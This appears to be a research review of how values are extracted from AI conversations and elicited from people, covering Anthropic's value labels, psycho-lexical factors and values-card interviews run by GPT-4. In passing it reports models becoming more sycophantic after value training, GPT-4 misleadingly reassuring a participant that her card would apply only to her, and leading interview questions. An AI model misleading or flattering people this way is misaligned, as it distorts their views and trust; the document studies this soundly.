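Claude 3 Opus strongly resisted users in 9.5 percent of conversations, compared with 3.0 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People used Opus more for fiction and academic papers, which probably explains much of the gap. The researchers describe Opus as more "values-laden" even on similar tasks, but the difference in resistance disappears when the tasks match. In creative writing, Opus strongly resisted users in 7.9 percent of conversations, compared with 9.4 percent in the main sample, which was mostly Sonnet. In software development, it never strongly resisted them.

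### How far to trust the labels

Six reviewers checked the labels on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted 98.8 percent of the results for Claude's values (all but one) and 93.8 percent for users' values. Reviewers thought of the values they would have listed and checked whether the model's list covered them, which is an easier test than producing the same list independently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't test whether two reviewers would agree.

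*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (Arora, Schluter and colleagues, 2026) used the same extraction instructions with a harder check. A smaller model from Mistral labelled answers from four existing datasets. For each of fifteen values, three people read 100 answers that had that label. They saw the label next to three others and could pick any, all or none. At least one of the three picked the model's label in 77 percent of cases, ranging from 99 percent for violence to 38 percent for empathy. In 46 percent of cases, the three people had no label in common.

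The smaller model may have made more mistakes than Claude would. But Arora and colleagues think people overlooked empathy because they expect it from any chatbot. Huang and colleagues' reviewers also had trouble deciding when ordinary helpfulness deserved a label. This matters because people expect every chatbot to show the most common values on Anthropic's list, such as helpfulness and professionalism.

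Agreement between models can't replace agreement between people. When Zhang and colleagues had five models match survey questions to Schwartz's ten values, all five connected a question about the importance of friends with both stimulation and conformity, possibly because they share an odd reading of the question.

### Whose values are they?

If Claude writes a prayer for a user, the extraction model may list "religious devotion" among Claude's values. Huang and colleagues say devotion shaped the text, but it's unclear whether Claude "holds" the value. The same problem affects the list of users' values. Authenticity was the most common, and it came up most in writing marketing content, fiction and career materials. Many of these users may have wanted an advertisement that sounds sincere, which is different from wanting to live authentically.

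You could settle some of these cases by asking the person. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people text a chatbot for a month. A model then predicted from the chats how each person would answer Schwartz's 57-item questionnaire. Its predictions matched their answers moderately well, but it overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition. Participants complained that it made too much of things they had happened to mention. Extraction is also likely to miss what people don't talk about, which may include customs they take for granted.

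Thirteen of the 20 participants left the study convinced that AI can understand human values, so a profile can be persuasive even when it has systematic errors. Yun and colleagues warn that a chatbot could use the appearance of understanding to mislead people.

Extraction can describe people better when they have written about their reasons. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) used Kaleido, the model trained on ValuePrism, to name the values in explanations that people and language models gave for moral judgements. It grouped the results into 60 values and compared how often people and models mentioned each one. Using one extractor for both makes the comparison fairer, but Kaleido learned its vocabulary from GPT-4, so it might miss values that GPT-4 rarely named, even when people's explanations express them.

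### From 3,307 values to four axes

Anthropic's list is too long to use for comparing models. For Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, researchers merged the 3,307 values into 339 by hand. They then sampled 309,815 conversations, divided equally between three newer models and 20 languages, and had Claude mark each value as present or absent. After adjusting for the task, the topic and the user's values, they looked for values that tended to appear together. They found four axes:

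- Deference or caution: accommodating the user's wishes, or guarding against harm.
- Warmth or rigor: encouragement, or accuracy.
- Depth or brevity: explaining at length, or doing only what the user asked.
- Candor or execution: admitting uncertainty, or delivering a polished result.

Together the axes account for only 15 percent of the variation in Claude's values. The models differ only a little on average. Opus 4.7 was furthest from the overall mean, by about a quarter of a standard deviation towards caution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could come away with different impressions of it. Because Claude also did the labelling, some of the difference between languages may come from how it interprets politeness in each one.

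### A value system built from words

Psychologists have long used what they call the psycho-lexical approach, which assumes that a language develops words for whatever matters to its speakers. They collect words for values from dictionaries, ask people to rate them, and look for words whose ratings rise and fall together. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, adapted this approach to chatbots in five steps:

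1. They collected text written by language models and had a model split it into "perceptions", short statements that reflect a value. One example is "Belief in following one's heart and pursuing joyful projects".
2. Kaleido named the values behind each perception.
3. They removed near-duplicates and kept the more frequent name in each case, which reduced 1,183 names to 123.
4. They gave 33 language models 21 different instructions each, which made 693 test subjects. Every subject answered 123 requests for advice, and another model scored the answers on all 123 values.
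5. They used principal component analysis, a method that finds groups of scores that vary together, to reduce the values to five factors.

For the scoring, they used a method for measuring values in ordinary text without a questionnaire, which Ye, Xie and colleagues developed in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* (2024). The next table shows which of Schwartz's ten values each factor correlates with most strongly.

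| Factor | Typical values | Strongest correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Social responsibility | Equity, empathy, teamwork | Benevolence (0.645) |
| Risk-taking | Challenge, boldness, adventure | Security (−0.779) |
| Rule-following | Realism, order, responsibility | Security (0.624) |
| Self-competence | Confidence, impact, proactivity | Achievement (0.655) |
| Rationality | Objectivity, evidence, logic | Universalism (0.465) |

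Four of the factors look familiar. For example, risk-taking against security resembles Schwartz's axis from openness to conservation. This is unsurprising, because 19 of the 21 instructions told a model to desire one of Schwartz's nineteen narrower values. Those instructions produced much of the variation that the analysis summarised. Rationality is the newest factor, but it is the least reliable and contains only four values.

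Ye and colleagues claim that their factors fit language models better than Schwartz's values do.

| Test | Five factors | Schwartz's ten | Schwartz's four broad groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFI (1 is a perfect fit) | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.56 |
| RMSEA (0 is a perfect fit) | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Safer of two models identified | 87% | 74% | 81% |

CFI and RMSEA both measure how well a grouping explains the correlations between scores. Researchers usually want a CFI of at least 0.90 and an RMSEA below about 0.08, so none of the three groupings fits well, and by RMSEA the five factors fit worst. The comparison also gives the new factors an advantage, because the researchers derived them from half of the data and tested them on the other half, whereas software assigned the 123 values to Schwartz's categories by similarity of meaning. The safety result is more useful, although the accuracy varied by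 9 to 16 points between trials, more than the gap between the five factors and Schwartz's four groups.

The list also has the weaknesses of the tools used to make it. Ye and colleagues cite a 91 percent approval rate as evidence that Kaleido names values well, but Sorensen and colleagues reported that rate for GPT-4's entries in ValuePrism. Ye and colleagues also report that an average conversation involved 47.6 of their 123 values, as evidence that the list covers real conversations. Huang and colleagues, whose method allowed any label, found four values per conversation. A tool that finds 47 values in a conversation is probably counting many that barely matter to it.

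### Training on extracted values

Ye and colleagues used people's comparisons of answers to calculate an ideal score for each of their factors, which was the maximum for four factors and the minimum for risk-taking. They then tuned a model towards those scores. It was slightly more helpful than a model tuned in the same way on Schwartz's ten values (2.16 compared with 2.13) and somewhat more harmless (−1.26 compared with −1.40). The target is the same for every request, so someone planning a year abroad and someone investing their pension would both get a model that avoids risk.

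Arora and colleagues took pairs of answers in which only one had a given label, such as "empathy", and trained models to prefer that one, even when the original judges had preferred the other. This reversed the judges' preference in 35,352 of the 66,509 empathy pairs, or more than half. They tuned eight open models this way, once for each of the fifteen values.

The models expressed the chosen value more often, but other values changed too, including some that contrast with it. Training on positive values made the models safer, while training on any of the values made them sound more like a person and be more validating and sycophantic.

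## Values cards and the interview that produces them

A chatbot interviews a person, writes a values card and asks them whether the card is right. This gives the person a chance to object, which they don't have when a model labels their chat with a value such as "authenticity". The format comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, the research group to which Joe Edelman, Oliver Klingefjord and Ryan Lowe belong.

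### From criteria to attention

Klingefjord and colleagues start from Charles Taylor's definition of values as a kind of language for evaluating options, in which one option can be noble and another mundane. This definition excludes mere means to an end, but it gives an interviewer little idea of what to write down. People asked to name their values usually answer with goals, rules or slogans.

*Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice* (Edelman, 2021) proposed recording what people pay attention to. Economists tend to study the moment when someone picks from a set of options, but the person had to come up with the options first. In Edelman's example, he says something witty to his colleagues instead of staying silent or using his second-best joke. He had already decided to focus on finding witty things to say, and he thinks this earlier decision reveals more about him than the choice of joke.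 He calls such a decision an attentional policy. Klingefjord and colleagues use the term for any criterion a person pays attention to when choosing.

Attention is limited, so these policies compete for it. Edelman would like to be kind, honest, tactful, humble and inspiring, but he can't look for all of that in the same moment. The policies someone follows therefore give some indication of their priorities, as Schwartz's centred scores do, although a list of policies contains no numbers.

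An interviewer can check whether a person really has a policy by asking for recent cases. Someone who looks for chances to be vulnerable should be able to name a few, including some they let pass. They should also know when the policy doesn't apply. Edelman, for example, doesn't try to be vulnerable with his father or when giving directions to a stranger.

Many attentional policies aren't values. Drivers watch the road because they don't want to crash, and an employee may speak carefully because the boss fires people who don't. Edelman contrasts these with a decision to be more honest with friends. The person in this example opens up to a friend, finds that the friendship grows closer, and comes to see honesty as part of what a good friendship is. A policy that someone regards as part of living well is a constitutive attentional policy. Edelman suggests several ways to recognise one:

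- Ask why the policy is wise. People usually defend a merely useful policy with a few reasons that all point to one result. For a constitutive policy, they give scattered reasons and feel that there are more to discover.
- Ask what they would do if the result were guaranteed. A driver who couldn't crash would happily look at the scenery.
- Ask whether they would let a clone do it. You might send a clone to check that a restaurant is open, but you wouldn't send one to dinner with a friend.
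- Ask where their attention goes. Someone with a merely useful policy keeps an eye on whether it is working.

Edelman says these signs almost always coincide but gives no figures. He also leaves out political causes and ideas about how other people should live, such as how a father should behave.

The last step is to group the policies. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice. By this definition, "honesty" is the name of several values, because two honest people may look for different things.

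### Why Edelman thinks no short list can be complete

Edelman concludes that nobody can write a short, complete list of universal human values. A short list has to use broad words such as "community" or "success", which give no guidance on what to pay attention to. It also has to leave out the more specific values that only small groups have discovered, which he estimates number in the millions.

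If you accept his definition of a value, the point about broad words follows almost automatically. It doesn't show that Schwartz was wrong, because he was classifying motives and never meant the word "benevolence" to guide anyone through a conversation. Parappan and Henao sorted ValuePrism's entries into Schwartz's ten values, and the sorting worked well, so a short list of categories can cover thousands of specific values.

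The claim about small groups is empirical, and "millions" is a guess. Hanel and colleagues' study gives the claim some support, because the students in it seldom thought of the same example of a value. But they usually recognised other people's examples, which suggests that many specific values aren't as private as Edelman implies.

### What is on a card

A values card has a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of attentional policies. Each policy opens with a word or two in capitals that names the thing to look for. Two of the cards came from a question about a ten-year-old who won't do his homework:

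| Part of the card | Discipline | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Inspiring Discipline | Igniting Curiosity |
| Summary | ChatGPT should inspire discipline | ChatGPT should spark the user's curiosity and help them spark it in others |
| A policy from the list | "ROLE MODELS that embody discipline" | "OPPORTUNITIES to guide the user towards their passions" |
| Another policy | "STRATEGIES for instilling discipline" | "SIGNS of genuine curiosity in the user" |

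Some of the policies on the cards are vague, although Klingefjord and colleagues write that they are never nebulous. For example, "strategies for instilling discipline" wouldn't help someone who didn't know how to instil discipline. The curiosity card has a more vivid line about the moments when the user's eyes light up, but ChatGPT can't see anyone's eyes in a typed conversation. That line is also about the user, who is the parent, while the curiosity that matters for the homework is the child's.

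Part of the trouble is that Edelman's definition concerns what people look for in their own choices, while the researchers asked participants what ChatGPT should consider when it answers somebody else. The resulting cards mix the two. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that the best values for a person and for a chatbot may differ, giving therapy as an example.

### The interview

Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make the ten-year-old behave. In the third, someone wants to know what weapons the rioters used on January 6, when a crowd attacked the US Capitol in 2021. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant, with instructions to use one or more of these lines of questioning:

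- Similar choices: GPT-4 usually begins by asking what the person pays attention to when they choose by the value they are describing.
- The underlying good: if the person offers a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good thing the rule is there to protect. Someone who thinks the girl should talk to her religious leader may want her to have wise mentors.
- The person's history: GPT-4 asks for a time when they lived by this value or a similar one, and what they paid attention to then.
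- Role models: if no story comes to mind, GPT-4 asks about someone they admire for this value, and what that person would pay attention to.

GPT-4 also has instructions to check that the policies are constitutive. A separate prompt then turns the policies into a card, which the participant can keep changing until satisfied. The whole study, including voting afterwards, took a median of 15 minutes.

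When Edelman proposed interviews of this kind in 2021, he said he wasn't suggesting them for large-scale data collection. He conceded that they demand more introspection and verbal skill than making a choice, and that the answers are much harder to verify. A chatbot makes the interviews cheap to run. It also suggests words to people who struggle to find them, which makes it harder to know whether the words on the card are theirs or the chatbot's.

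### When two cards count as one

People who care about the same thing rarely describe it in the same way, so the researchers needed a rule for merging cards. Software finds existing cards with similar lists of policies, ignoring the titles and summaries. A language model then decides whether the new card and an existing one express the same value. It should merge them only if all of these are true:

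1. Someone who followed one list would pay attention to exactly the same things as someone who followed the other.
2. A person who produced one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
3. The cards are about equally detailed.
4. The people who produced them would see any difference between the lists as an oversight, and would agree to correct both cards.

If the model finds a match, the participant sees the existing card and says how well it represents them. If it doesn't, the new card is added to the collection. So the first person to express a value settles the wording for everyone whose card the model later matches to that first card.

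For two of the tests, a language model judges what people would feel or agree to. When the researchers asked participants about the merged cards, 95 percent felt that theirs represented them well. The researchers don't describe asking any pair of participants whether they would correct their cards to match.

The tests are strict as written, yet interviews with about 485 people produced only 85 different cards, or nearly six people per card. People may agree that much. GPT-4 may also have written similar cards for people who differ, or applied the tests loosely. Interviewing the same person twice, with GPT-4 keeping no memory of the first conversation, would help separate these explanations, because both interviews should produce the same card if the card describes the person. Klingefjord and colleagues do not report doing this.

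### "Religious Adherence"

Klingefjord and colleagues published one participant's interview in full. A language model had rated her opening answer about abortion the most ideological. She wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that the baby has a soul, and that an abortion would be murder. GPT-4 asked for a personal story, and she replied with the commandment against killing. It then asked for a difficult decision in which her faith had guided her.

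She then told it that she had once thought she was pregnant while at college. She was already a Christian, and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. She had since matured in her faith and was no longer pro-choice. As the researchers hoped, asking about her personal history produced a story that explains far more than her opening answer.

GPT-4 asked what stood out to her about that time. She remembered being scared and worried and not fully considering the outcome of her actions, and said she now thinks about how others would feel. She added that the Bible gives guidance for just about any circumstance. GPT-4 asked whether consulting the Bible made her more confident and more aligned with her values, and she agreed. It then presented a card titled "Religious Adherence", with an instruction for ChatGPT to help users adhere to their religious beliefs.

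| What the card lists | The nearest thing she had said |
|---|---|
| Situations where the user's beliefs guide their decisions | Christians should turn to the Bible when they don't know what to do |
| Feelings of loyalty and blessing | She had mentioned fear and worry, but neither loyalty nor blessing |
| Actions that align with the user's beliefs | God forbids killing, and this includes abortion |
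| Consequences of not adhering to those beliefs | She hadn't considered the full outcome of her actions |

The card contains nothing about other people's feelings, which she had said she pays attention to, or about the unborn child, her starting point. Still, when GPT-4 asked whether the card was accurate, she answered, "Yes exactly. As long as the person is a Christian." She explained that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to adhere to their faith would violate her own.

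GPT-4 didn't change the card, but told her that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide conversations with all users. When it asked whether she was satisfied with the card, she said no, because she couldn't encourage anyone to follow a false religion. GPT-4 then asked her to think only of her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and it thanked her for submitting her value. The card still refers to "the user's religious beliefs" without specifying a religion.

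GPT-4's reassurance was also misleading. She gave her final answer believing that her card would affect only her, but the researchers wanted a single set of values for one model that everybody would use. *OpenAI x DFT*, the group's first report on the study, states this goal explicitly.

By the researchers' own standard, her limit belongs on the card at least as much as "feelings of loyalty and blessing". She objected to encouraging people in something she believes is a lie, and refusing to do that seems to be part of living well for her. The researchers could reply that the limit isn't a value, because Edelman excludes visions of how other people should live and the belief that only Christianity is true may look like one. But she wasn't asking ChatGPT to convert anyone.

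### What the answers of 500 Americans show

The researchers ran the study in 2023 with funding from OpenAI. They recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to match the US population by age, sex and political affiliation.

97 percent of these participants ended up with a card, so ordinary people can finish the interview, even if they start with a slogan like "Abortion is murder". The figure is little evidence that the cards are accurate, because GPT-4 had instructions to keep asking until it could write a card, and the woman who accepted hers only for fellow Christians presumably counts as a success.

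In a survey afterwards, 89.1 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well, answering 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who gave very ideological opening answers felt as strongly as others that their values expressed what they cared about, so the interview doesn't seem to have alienated them. However, participants were judging the interview and the voting, and none had used a model trained on the cards. *OpenAI x DFT* warns that satisfaction will probably fall once the cards have consequences that some people dislike.

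It is also hard to know what percentage of participants would say a card represents them even when it doesn't fit. Americans agreed with 81 percent of the ValuePrism entries they read, which GPT-4 had written without interviewing anybody, although agreeing with a statement is easier than finding that it represents you. Showing some participants a card from someone else's interview would have given a baseline.

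For comparison, the researchers also ran two consultations of 300 people each on Pol.is, the website used for Collective Constitutional AI. Participants in the card study gave higher ratings than the Pol.is participants on every relevant question. This is good evidence that people prefer being interviewed to voting on a list of statements, though they might prefer interviews even if the resulting cards were mediocre.

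Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether cards apply beyond the question that produced them. Participants saw cards from their own question mixed with cards from the other two, and selected the ones that would be wise to use. They chose cards from their own question 38.2 percent of the time and cards from the other questions 38.3 percent of the time. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the cards generalise to new situations.

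The way the cards were chosen makes this result less impressive. Each participant saw the six cards most similar to their own, out of 12 popular cards and 12 recent ones. They therefore saw a card from another question only if it resembled something they already valued. The result also fits poorly with the main argument for the format, which is that different situations call for different values. If a card about the Capitol riot suits a girl considering an abortion as well as one written for her, the cards may be recording general ideas about how a chatbot should behave.

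But participants turned down more than 60 percent of the other people's cards they saw, even though the researchers had picked cards similar to each participant's own. So participants weren't agreeing with everything, and their high approval of their own cards can't be pure politeness. Still, it is easier to pass over a stranger's card in a list than to reject one that an interviewer has just written for you.

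To decide which cards should take priority, the researchers also built a moral graph. GPT-4 wrote short stories in which someone moves from one card to another in a particular context, and each participant judged whether the people in three such stories had become wiser. "Wiser" here means that someone who has learned to choose by the new value no longer needs the old one, because the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it with other concerns. Participants agreed, for instance, that a parent who moves from inspiring discipline to igniting curiosity has become wiser. Each such agreement adds an arrow from the old card to the new one, and PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages by their links, identifies the highest-ranked cards in each context. The final graph has 85 cards and 100 arrows. According to the first report, only 2 of the 71 arrows with enough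 votes were removed because people disagreed about the direction. But GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people.

The 89 percent figure from this part of the study is described in three different ways. In the paper's main account, participants saw their own card between one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 percent agreed that its position was fair. An appendix gives 89 percent as the share of people with a less wise card who endorsed the winning card ahead of their own. Edelman and colleagues later gave it as the share who thought that both the process and the output were fair. The main account is the most specific and supports the weakest conclusion, because people can think their card's position is fair without thinking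 that the winning card is better. In the part of the graph that deals with religion, the winning card was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises personal conscience. It's hard to tell whether the woman who wanted people to do what the Bible says would have endorsed it.

### Whose words are on the card

For most of the interview, GPT-4 summarises what the person has said and then asks a question. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI interviewer, counts a question as leading if the interviewer introduces new content, builds in an assumption or evaluates the answer. By that standard, the published interview has several leading questions. GPT-4 said the participant had been "torn" between her situation and her faith, although she had only said that she was thinking of herself. When it asked whether certain thoughts opened up "new possibilities" and helped her towards "the right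 path", she repeated both phrases in her reply.

Leading questions aren't always a fault. *InterviewPlayground* (2026), a test environment for AI interviewers, counts them but notes that some interviewing styles use them on purpose. You could defend the card interview this way, because it is meant to help people put into words something they have never had to describe. In the study, 71 percent said it had clarified their thinking. But if the interview changed what people thought, their cards describe their values after talking to GPT-4. The study has no record of their values beforehand, so it can't show whether GPT-4 uncovered those values or influenced them.

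*OpenAI x DFT* concedes in a footnote that there isn't always a value underneath a rule, and that the chatbot then tends to find something else that matters to the person. The resulting card may be true of them, but it isn't the reason for what they came to say.

Participants could correct their cards, but evidence from writing assistants suggests that people rarely correct text a model writes for them. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote a paragraph for each of them, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 percent of these paragraphs. In 63 percent of cases they preferred the model's paragraph to their own, and about half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better.

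Other people then read both versions without knowing which paragraphs a model had written. The model's paragraphs made the writers seem more extreme, more confident and more alike. Most writers had said they didn't want to appear more extreme. In a follow-up, warning writers about such effects didn't change how often they edited or how often they chose the model's text.

So people can sincerely endorse a text that gives others the wrong idea of them. The participants in the card study had even less basis for judging their cards, because they never wrote one themselves to compare with GPT-4's. But GPT-4 learned about them through a whole conversation. Röttger and colleagues found that the distortion was about half as large when the model worked from a person's full paragraph as when it had only a rating, though it never disappeared.

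The direction of the change may depend on the task. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), people wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness, and the share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among those who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote without one. "Religious Adherence" looks more like this shift toward neutrality, since a claim that abortion is murder became a sentence that believers of any religion could accept. Klingefjord and colleagues count this as progress because the card is less ideological than the opening answer. The change probably helps people agree, but some of that agreement may come from GPT-4's wording.

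Edelman and colleagues make nearly the same criticism of free-text records, which they contrast with structured formats like the values card. They warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell what users would have said themselves from suggestions they simply accepted, and that satisfied users may have been subtly manipulated by the system. A values card's structure limits what can go on it, but doesn't show whether the participant or GPT-4 came up with a given line.

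A researcher could check the transcripts for this, line by line. They could also test whether a card predicts what its owner does. *Beyond Value Elicitation* (2025) describes such a test for privacy values. Participants played a role-playing game, and a few days later they answered ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether they would scan a QR code on a flyer to get a discount at a café. The researchers compared these answers with a language model's predictions from the game. A similar test for values cards could give a model someone's card, have it predict which of two answers to a new question that person would prefer, and then ask the person. The study of 500 Americans did not include a test like this.

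### Recent evidence on chatbots as interviewers

Chatbots seem able to get people talking. In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to be interviewed by text, by either a trained person or a small language model, about asking for help with their studies. The interviews took about the same time, but the model asked more than twice as many questions and got about 65 percent more text from each student. Two readers rated how specific the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and there was no detectable difference between the two groups.

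The study had too few students to rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point, which would be large on that scale. On the first day, the model repeated questions and produced irrelevant text, so the researchers discarded that day's four interviews and revised the system. They compared only what students said, but in the card study the riskier step comes afterwards, when a model reduces the conversation to a few lines.

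Participants' enthusiasm may not be specific to values cards. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an AI interviewer as polite, motivating, clear and impartial, and on average found the conversation pleasant, although they knew they were talking to a machine. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) also reports that participants liked the experience, but says that people should validate whatever the AI produces. It recommends AI interviewers only as a complement to human ones, for short, focused and low-risk work. An interview about abortion falls outside that recommendation because, though short, it is not low-risk.

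### One country and few applications

Klingefjord and colleagues studied only Americans because of the cost, and they say they don't yet know how well the interview works in countries such as Nigeria, China and the United Arab Emirates. Their three questions also reflected an American context. Matching the sample by age, sex and politics doesn't guarantee that it includes many Muslims, Hindus or Buddhists, so a card about "the user's religious beliefs" may rest on the views of people who were thinking of Christianity.

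Repeating the study elsewhere with the same interviewer might not settle the matter. Wu and Piper found that the morals GPT-4o drew from one story in different languages were much more alike than those people drew. If GPT-4 does the same when it writes cards, cards from Lagos could look similar to those from Ohio even if the participants' values differed. Comparing the transcripts as well as the cards would show how much of the similarity came from the participants.

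No other research group seems to have published a replication. The researchers planned to build a larger graph, with 100 questions and participants from around the world, and then train a model on it. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that formats of this kind still had few implementations by 2025.

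## Honesty written down in each format

Schwartz's survey, ValuePrism and the values card all record honesty, so comparing how they do it shows what each one leaves out. A useful test case is whether to tell a small lie when a friend who sang rather badly at a wedding asks you how it went.

### One item out of five

Item 45 of the Schwartz Value Survey is "HONEST (genuine, sincere)", as quoted on dooy.info, a website about the Dutch philosopher Herman Dooyeweerd. The item counts towards benevolence, which Macmillan's textbook table *Ten Cross-cultural Values, Ranked by Importance* describes as including being helpful, honest, forgiving and responsible. Common Cause Foundation's *Values Map colours* (2023), a map redrawn from Schwartz's work, puts "Honest" near "Loyal", "True friendship" and "Helpful".

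The words in brackets narrow the value. A sincere person means what they say but can still be wrong, so the item fits someone who hates pretence better than someone who cares mostly about getting the facts right.

Scoring removes more detail. Schwartz explains in *Basic Human Values* that a value's score is the average of the items he chose in advance to measure it. For benevolence, these are helpful, honest, forgiving, loyal and responsible. Suppose Ana rates honest 7 and loyal 3, Ben rates honest 3 and loyal 7, and both rate the other three items 5. Both score 5.0. There are 976 ways to answer the five items that average exactly 5.0. In the most extreme, the respondent is opposed to honesty and rates the other items very highly. Real answers vary less, because people who rate one of these items highly tend to rate the others highly too.

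Averaging matters for the wedding question because telling the truth and sparing the singer's feelings both come under benevolence, so a high score doesn't show which one a person would choose. The 21-item portrait questionnaire in the European Social Survey is even less help because neither of its two benevolence portraits mentions honesty. One describes someone who helps the people around them, and the other describes someone who is loyal to friends.

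The website about Dooyeweerd sorts Schwartz's items by that philosopher's "aspects" of life, which would separate the two sides of the wedding question. It puts honest, responsible and obedient under the juridical aspect, which concerns what is due to people, and helpful and forgiving under the ethical aspect. So whether the question looks like a conflict depends partly on which categories are used.

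### One word that opposes the lie

Sorensen and colleagues illustrate ValuePrism's format with nearly the same situation, telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings. They list honesty as opposing the lie, the friend's well-being as supporting it, and economic well-being as irrelevant. Their explanation for honesty is that if you value it, telling the truth may be better even if it hurts.

This clearly improves on the benevolence score, because both sides of the conflict are now visible. But the explanation begins with "if", and the entry doesn't show who values honesty or how much. It also reduces the choice to a lie or a painful truth. Someone at the wedding might look for a remark that is both true and kind, and the word "honesty" doesn't help them find one.

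### Three cards

Klingefjord and colleagues use honesty to show that one word can cover several values. They print three example cards but don't say whether participants wrote them. The last column below is invented.

| Card | What its holder tries to do | What they look for | At the wedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic Humility | Match claims to the evidence and update readily | Doubts about a claim; the line between fact and speculation | "It sounded flat to me, but I was at the back and I'm no musician." |
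| Honest Exchange | Speak carefully and invite the other person's view | Precise wording; details; openings for the other person | "The slow song was lovely and the fast one got away from you. How did it feel?" |
| Embodied Authenticity | Speak in line with their true self, even when it's hard | Whether the words feel right in the body; chances to speak from the heart | They notice themselves wince at the word "wonderful", and don't say it. |

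The cards would lead to three different conversations, none of which requires a lie or a flat verdict. But the cards also leave out how much their holders care about honesty and what they would do if every true remark was going to hurt.

Edelman (2021) makes the same point about the word in his essay on attentional policies. He finds "be honest" too vague to show what to look for, and gives two more specific versions. One is to notice what you feel about each subject and let it show, which resembles Embodied Authenticity. The other is to watch for false impressions your listener might form and correct them, which resembles Honest Exchange. In a worksheet on the same website, Values-Based Data Science & Design's *Two Types of*, readers take a value word, choose two contexts for it and write a very different attentional policy for each.

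That worksheet has room for two values, so anyone who writes "honesty" on it will finish with two. The three cards therefore don't show that people disagree about honesty. The Brazilian and British students matched every example of honesty correctly, so it may be one of the words that lose the least meaning in a questionnaire.

### When two people hold the same value

On Schwartz's survey, people share a value if they give it the same score. This is easy to check, but Ana and Ben have the same score for benevolence even though they rank honesty and loyalty in opposite order. Comparing their ratings of "honest" would distinguish them, but not two people who both rate honesty a 7 and would tell the singer different things.

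In a corpus or a list of extracted labels, two records share a value if they contain the same string. This test is too loose, because it treats "honesty" in an entry about a white lie and "honesty" in an entry about a tax return as the same value. It is also too strict, because it treats "honesty" and "truthfulness" as different values until somebody merges them. Anthropic's labels from real conversations include transparency, authenticity and historical accuracy, any of which could be what a person means by honesty.

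With values cards, two people share a value if they attend to the same things. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a value must be specific, or the claim that a group shares it is empty. They want it to be easy to verify who belongs to the group and where its boundaries are.

Of the three tests, this one comes closest to what most people mean by sharing a value, but it doesn't measure partial overlap. The Epistemic Humility and Honest Exchange cards both include attention to the limits of your own knowledge. If you treat those two lines as the same, the cards have seven different lines in total and share one of them. The test still counts them as different values, no closer to each other than either is to a card about discipline.

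A graded measure would keep the overlap. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) uses one for data from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Each participant picked a realistic question, chose the values that mattered to their judgement from a list, added any that were missing, ranked them and wrote an answer. The distance between two participants is how much one ranked list would have to change to match the other, and replacing a value with one of similar meaning counts as a small change. Distances were smallest between people from the same country answering questions on the same topic, and they grew when the topic changed, even within one country.

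### How many people share a card

GPT-4 used each distinct value name in ValuePrism about 23 times across 31,000 situations, and the card study had about six people for each card. These figures are hard to compare because one counts repeated names and the other counts people. A fairer comparison is the number of values recorded for each situation. ValuePrism lists about three, whereas the card study produced an average of 28 cards for each of its three questions.

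People are also spread unevenly over the cards, which the average of six doesn't show. Klingefjord and colleagues found 60 conversations in which the participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, and these produced 20 cards. The most common card, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22 percent of the conversations, or about 13. The other 47 or so were spread over the remaining 19 cards, an average of between two and three each.

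### From a score back to a card

Schwartz's theory gives some reason to think you might be able to work out Ana's card from her rating of 7 for honesty, because he thinks that values direct attention. In his example, two women consider the same job offer. One attends to the freedom it would give her and the other to the limits it would put on her social life, and each sees the offer in light of what she values most.

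So you should be able to predict from a score roughly where someone will look, but no more than that, since a 7 for honesty fits all three honesty cards and any number of others. Even among the 60 women who had faced the same decision, guessing the most common card would have been right about one time in five.

Yao and colleagues tested a similar translation. Their participants chose values for each question and also filled in the 21-item portrait questionnaire. A language model converted the chosen values into Schwartz's ten, keeping their order of importance. For pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently, the researchers checked whether the questionnaire put them in the same order. It did so about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Participants' own questionnaires predicted their rankings better than questionnaires from people with very different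 profiles, so the scores contain some information.

The result is weak partly because priorities changed with the topic, so a single profile can't match them all. On questions about law, rights and social justice, conformity had more weight than self-direction (0.201 compared with 0.153). On questions about personal life choices, self-direction had about three times the weight of conformity (0.361 compared with 0.115).

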